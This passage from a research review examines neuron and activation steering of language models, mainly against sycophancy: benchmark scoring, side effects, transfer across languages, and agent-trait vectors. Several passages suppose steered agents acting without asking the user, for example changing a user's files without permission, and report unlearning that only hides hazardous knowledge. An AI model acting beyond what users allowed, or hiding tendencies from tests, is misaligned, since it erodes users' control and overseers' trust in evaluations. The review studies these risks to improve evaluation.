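- Transfer: whether the edit works on prompts unlike those the researchers tuned it on, and whether the method works in other models. A list of neurons can't transfer to an unrelated model, because neuron 271 in one has nothing to do with neuron 271 in the other.

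All the main neuron experiments measured the size of the effect. The table shows which other tests each experiment included. A dash marks a test missing from the results described so far.

| Experiment | Specificity | Coherence | Ability | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, false claims | Two kinds of sycophancy, for ablation only | Noted at a higher strength | — | New prompts, several models |
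| O'Brien and colleagues, sycophancy | Several kinds of sycophancy | — | — | Several question sets, two models |
| Lee and colleagues, aggression | — | Examples only | — | Four models |
| Deng and colleagues, personality (NPTI) | — | Fluency score | Maths | New questions, four models |
| Zheng and colleagues, personality (DPN-LE) | — | Fluency score | Maths, factual questions | Two models |
| Lai and colleagues, style | Meaning of the text | Perplexity | — | Two sizes of one model |
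| *Neuron Persona Library* | — | Judge's rating | — | One prompt |

DPN-LE's best personality scores and its scores for maths and factual knowledge came from different settings, so they don't show that one setting can change personality strongly and leave the model's abilities intact.

### Neurons against trained methods

The second part of Shone and Dunlap's study is the most direct comparison between neurons and other steering methods. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output, using passages that strongly activate each neuron, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. Steering with these neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods and needed no labelled examples.

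The neurons worked less well as detectors. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Training therefore seems to help more with recognising a behaviour than with producing it.

The steering result comes from adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream. It doesn't show that ablating or doubling the same neuron would work as well, because the effects of those edits depend on when the neuron is active. Trained methods also vary widely in quality, so how impressive the result is depends on which ones it matches.

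### How AxBench scores steering

*AxBench* (2025) provides a shared benchmark for such methods, with 500 concepts taken from descriptions of SAE features in Gemma-2 models. The task is to make a model include a concept in its reply to an ordinary instruction, usually one unrelated to the concept. In one example from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), the instruction is to name some minor houses in the fantasy series *A Song of Ice and Fire*, while the model is steered towards terms about online gambling and casinos.

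A judge model gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero. Some invented replies to the fantasy question show how this works:

| Reply | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the houses and never mentions gambling | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
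| Lists the houses, with a vague hint of betting | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Writes about casinos and barely mentions the houses | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| The same, in clumsy English | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Repeats the word "casino" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lists the houses and describes their feuds as bets | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An ordinary average would give the first reply 1.33, even though the steering had no effect on it. The harmonic mean prevents this, but it doesn't show which part went wrong, as with the two replies that scored 1.5. Averaging over many replies loses more information. A method with an average of 0.9 might score 0.9 on most replies, or it might succeed perfectly on 45 per cent of them and fail completely on the rest. For controlling sycophancy, the second case would be much worse.

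*AxBench* concluded that steering through a model's internal activations was still "far behind" prompting and fine-tuning. It introduced a method, ReFT-r1, that closed part of the gap by learning its steering direction from examples.

*AxBench* is only a rough guide to how well a method controls traits. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that its concepts are often very narrow and that its prompts are not designed to test them. A model can mention gambling in reply to almost any prompt, but it can be sycophantic only if the prompt contains an opinion, a mistake or some work to praise. A method could therefore do well on *AxBench* and still fail to make a model disagree with a user who is wrong.

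### Later results on the same scale

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* tested SAE features unfairly. They matched features in Gemma-2-9B with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas they say *AxBench* used one strength for all. With these changes, features matched to tags from several of the sites scored about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA adapters, but below prompting.

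Part of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts. A tag such as "baseball" is simpler than many SAE descriptions, and prompting also scored higher with the tags. LoRA might have too, but its score came from *AxBench*'s original concepts. The result still matters for neurons because it shows that a poor choice of features or strength can make a method look poor. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless call feature steering a form of controlled damage and doubt its usefulness in finished products.

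Trained methods have come closer to fine-tuning, or passed it. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a small trained add-on called a shift adapter scored 0.867 on Gemma-2-2B, against 0.914 for a LoRA adapter. A-PSR, a method from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), beats prompting on *AxBench*'s overall score. It combines a learned direction with a gate that sets the strength separately for each token. A neuron's activation acts as a similar gate, so the *Neuron Persona Library* may lose part of A-PSR's advantage by applying a constant push.

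The ranking changes again when researchers count more side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. It measured how clearly each reply expressed the concept, and combined eleven kinds of side effect, including losses in fluency, maths, general knowledge and safety, into one score. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. For most methods with adjustable strength, turning up the strength increased both the expression of the concept and the side effects.

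At its chosen strength in the 9B model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average side effect of 0.12. This average gives equal weight to eleven measures, each scaled to its own range. A value of 0.12 could mean a loss of 12 per cent of the range on every measure, or a complete collapse on one measure, which alone would add 0.09, and small losses on the rest. Someone who needs a model to stay good at maths would have to check the maths score separately.

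The method in this comparison closest to a neuron edit is AUSteer, which steers selected components within the model, each with its own strength. AUSteer is missing from Yang and colleagues' table of the 2B model's results in other languages, which omits methods whose overall gain in English was below 0.1, so it presumably did poorly in English. It chooses what to steer without training the intervention itself, and methods of this kind generally had worse side effects for the same gain. Most neuron edits also work this way, though AUSteer's result may not apply to them.

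Prompting still has the practical drawback of lacking a strength setting. An experimenter can ask for "slightly less flattery" but can't strengthen the request by a tenth. Yang and colleagues see adjustable strength, and the strong effects it makes possible, as the main reason to keep using activation methods.

The comparison also depends on how much coherence a test demands. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescored several methods on 50 *AxBench* concepts, counting only concepts for which every method reached a minimum rating for fluency and for following the instruction. A minimum of 1.0 out of 2 changed little. Above 1.2, scores fell sharply, most of all for the methods with the strongest steering effects. At 1.5, one method's average improvement over the unsteered model rose from 96 to 119 per cent, but only because the concepts it handled badly had been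 excluded. By 1.7, no concepts were left. A claim that an edit works "while remaining coherent" should therefore be accompanied by the threshold and the number of prompts that passed it.

### One vector with four effects

Steering a model more strongly doesn't always produce more of the same trait. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that steered for a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered for their own task, but whose sum steered for a third, unrelated task. The tasks included making replies negative in tone.

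Pushing the residual stream harder can reverse the effect on the model's behavior. Suppose an experimenter applies a push of strength s, and two later neurons respond. One promotes flattery by s − 1 and the other promotes bluntness by 3 × (s − 3), and each adds nothing when its value is negative. At a strength of 2, flattery leads by 1. At 4, the two are equal, and at 5, bluntness leads by 2. An experimenter who tested only strengths up to 3 would conclude that the push makes the model flatter people.

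Adding vectors together can go wrong in the same way. Let a and b be the strengths of two pushes, and let a third neuron have the input a + b − 1.5. Either push alone at a strength of 1 leaves the input at −0.5, so the neuron stays inactive. Together they raise it to 0.5, and the neuron can promote a behaviour that neither push produces alone. So even if one vector makes a model less sycophantic and another makes it more polite, only a test of both together can show whether the model becomes politely honest. Hewitt also cites van der Weij and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2026), who found it difficult to steer several concepts at once reliably, though both groups also offer ways to improve it.

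Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the experiments show that such vectors exist, not that they are common. A critic could call them less natural than vectors made from averages or SAEs, but Hewitt sees no good reason to think so and notes that trained vectors generally steer better. Ordinary controls, such as DPN-LE for agreeableness and Causal-Steer for formality, have a more reassuring record.

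Those results hold only for the strengths, models and prompts tested. On Anthropic's persona tests, *Steer Like the LLM* found that with some methods, the output eventually lost both coherence and the trait as the strength increased. The control-window law sets an upper limit on the useful strength of a single neuron, but Hewitt's result shows that the behaviour could also change below that limit. A developer who has tested a sycophancy edit at strengths of 0.5 and 1 should therefore run new tests before using 0.75, and especially before using 1.5.

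### Five traits and one shared effect

Different vectors can also have the same effect. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) made vectors for five traits of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools): autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (here, willingness to take risks) and deference. Yap derived each vector from a linear probe on SAE features, as O'Brien and colleagues did for sycophancy.

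The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then worked on 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78 per cent of its tool calls were questions to the user. The table shows each vector's effects at a strength of 2, measured as Cohen's d.

| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Largest effect on another trait | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
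| Autonomy | +0.94 | +1.00 (tool use) | 0.94 |
| Tool use | +0.62 | +0.68 (autonomy) | 0.91 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | +1.29 (autonomy) | 0.40 |
| Risk calibration | +0.40 | +1.29 (autonomy) | 0.31 |
| Deference | −0.52 | +0.75 (tool use) | 0.69 |

None of the vectors had a ratio above 1, which would mean that it affected its own trait most. The table leaves out the other vectors' effects on deference, which mirror their effects on autonomy. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly moved the model along a single axis, from deferring to the user towards acting independently.

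The measures exaggerate this somewhat. A task counted as autonomous if the model asked the user nothing and as deferential if it asked at least once, so the two scores were exact opposites. The autonomy and deference vectors therefore could not have had a ratio above 1, however specific they were. A model that did nothing also counted as fully autonomous, because it asked no questions. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on autonomy, but they mostly stopped the model from asking questions without making it do anything else. The evidence for a shared axis is better for the other three vectors, which all clearly increased the use of other tools.

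Even those three had different secondary effects. With the autonomy vector, 48 per cent of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector at a strength of 3, 88 per cent were web searches.

Yap built a vector to increase deference, the trait closest to sycophancy, but adding it lowered the deference score because the model asked the user questions less often. The vector may not control deference as intended. Asking questions may also be a bad measure of deference, since a model that follows instructions very literally might do the task without asking.

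An edit meant to reduce sycophancy could have a similar hidden effect. If it works by making the model generally more independent, the model might correct more false claims but also stop asking permission before it changes a user's files. A test that contained only false claims would miss the second change. Yap didn't test sycophancy, so this risk is hypothetical, but it is a reason to check an agent's other behaviour.

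Choosing separate neurons for each trait would not necessarily solve the problem. Yap's vectors were almost at right angles, with cosines of at most 0.086, yet their effects overlapped. Most act in different layers, which makes the cosines hard to interpret, but the tool-use and risk vectors act in the same layer and had a cosine of only −0.065. Edits can be separate inside the model and still lead to the same behaviour. Similarly, the same three attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B affected several dissimilar personas.

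The best strength also differed between traits. The next table gives the average number of tool calls per task, excluding questions to the user. Brackets show the share of tasks in which the model called no tools, which Yap uses as a rough sign of incoherence.

| Strength | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) | 0.30 (38%) |
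| 1 | 0.88 (22%) | 0.72 (52%) | 0.44 (58%) |
| 2 | 2.10 (30%) | 1.48 (58%) | 1.22 (46%) |
| 3 | 1.92 (36%) | 4.00 (26%) | 0.00 (100%) |
| 5 | 0.00 (100%) | Not reported | Not reported |

A strength of 3 worked best for the tool-use vector and had about the same effect as 2 for the autonomy vector, but with the deference vector it left the model unable to use tools at all. At strength 2, the tool-use vector left the model doing nothing in more than half of the tasks, so anyone who stopped there would have thought the vector had failed. The size of the push doesn't fully explain these differences, because pushes of roughly similar size relative to the stream had very different effects. With 50 tasks per setting, chance could explain the smaller differences but not the collapses.

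The probes for tool use and risk calibration used the same SAE and did almost equally well on examples kept out of their training (R² of 0.792 and 0.795), but only the tool-use vector changed the model's behavior in a useful way. A probe that predicts new examples well is therefore weak evidence that an edit will work. Timing can also affect the result. The autonomy vector had no detectable effect when Yap applied it only while the model was writing. It had to be present while the model read the prompt. Two edits with the same vector and strength can therefore have different results if they act at different times, though other models may not behave this way, because three quarters of this model's layers use a different design from ordinary attention.

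### New languages and retrained models

Yang and colleagues tested whether steering tuned on English prompts still works in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows five of the methods they tried on Gemma-2-2B. Gains and losses are in points on the 0-to-2 scale, compared with the unsteered model in the same language. The last column shows the share of the gain in overall score that remained in the other languages.

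| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA adapter | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |
| FLAS (a network generates the edit) | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 43% |

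With every method except FLAS, the concept appeared as strongly as before, but the replies answered the question less well. The simple difference of averages, which researchers also use to make persona vectors, had the same effect on the concept in every language but lost more than half of its overall benefit. If a sycophancy edit behaved like this, results that measured only flattery would show perfect transfer even though users got worse answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose each method's strength on the same English prompts they used for the English scores, so those scores may be slightly too high.

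How well an edit works also depends on the number of training examples. With only a few, the difference of averages kept a relatively large share of its full effect, while A-PSR and LoRA needed more to approach theirs. The method that works best with 144 examples per concept may therefore not be the best when only a handful are available, as in some of the neuron experiments.

An edit can more plausibly transfer to a new model if that model is a fine-tuned version of the old one. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. An edit to the original might therefore still work after fine-tuning, but someone would have to test this for sycophancy.

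They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Neuron edits against sycophancy could have the same weakness, since a low score on the test prompts doesn't show whether the tendency is gone or only hidden on similar prompts. Researchers could check by rewording the user's challenge, moving it later in a long conversation, or training the edited model a little further and testing it again.
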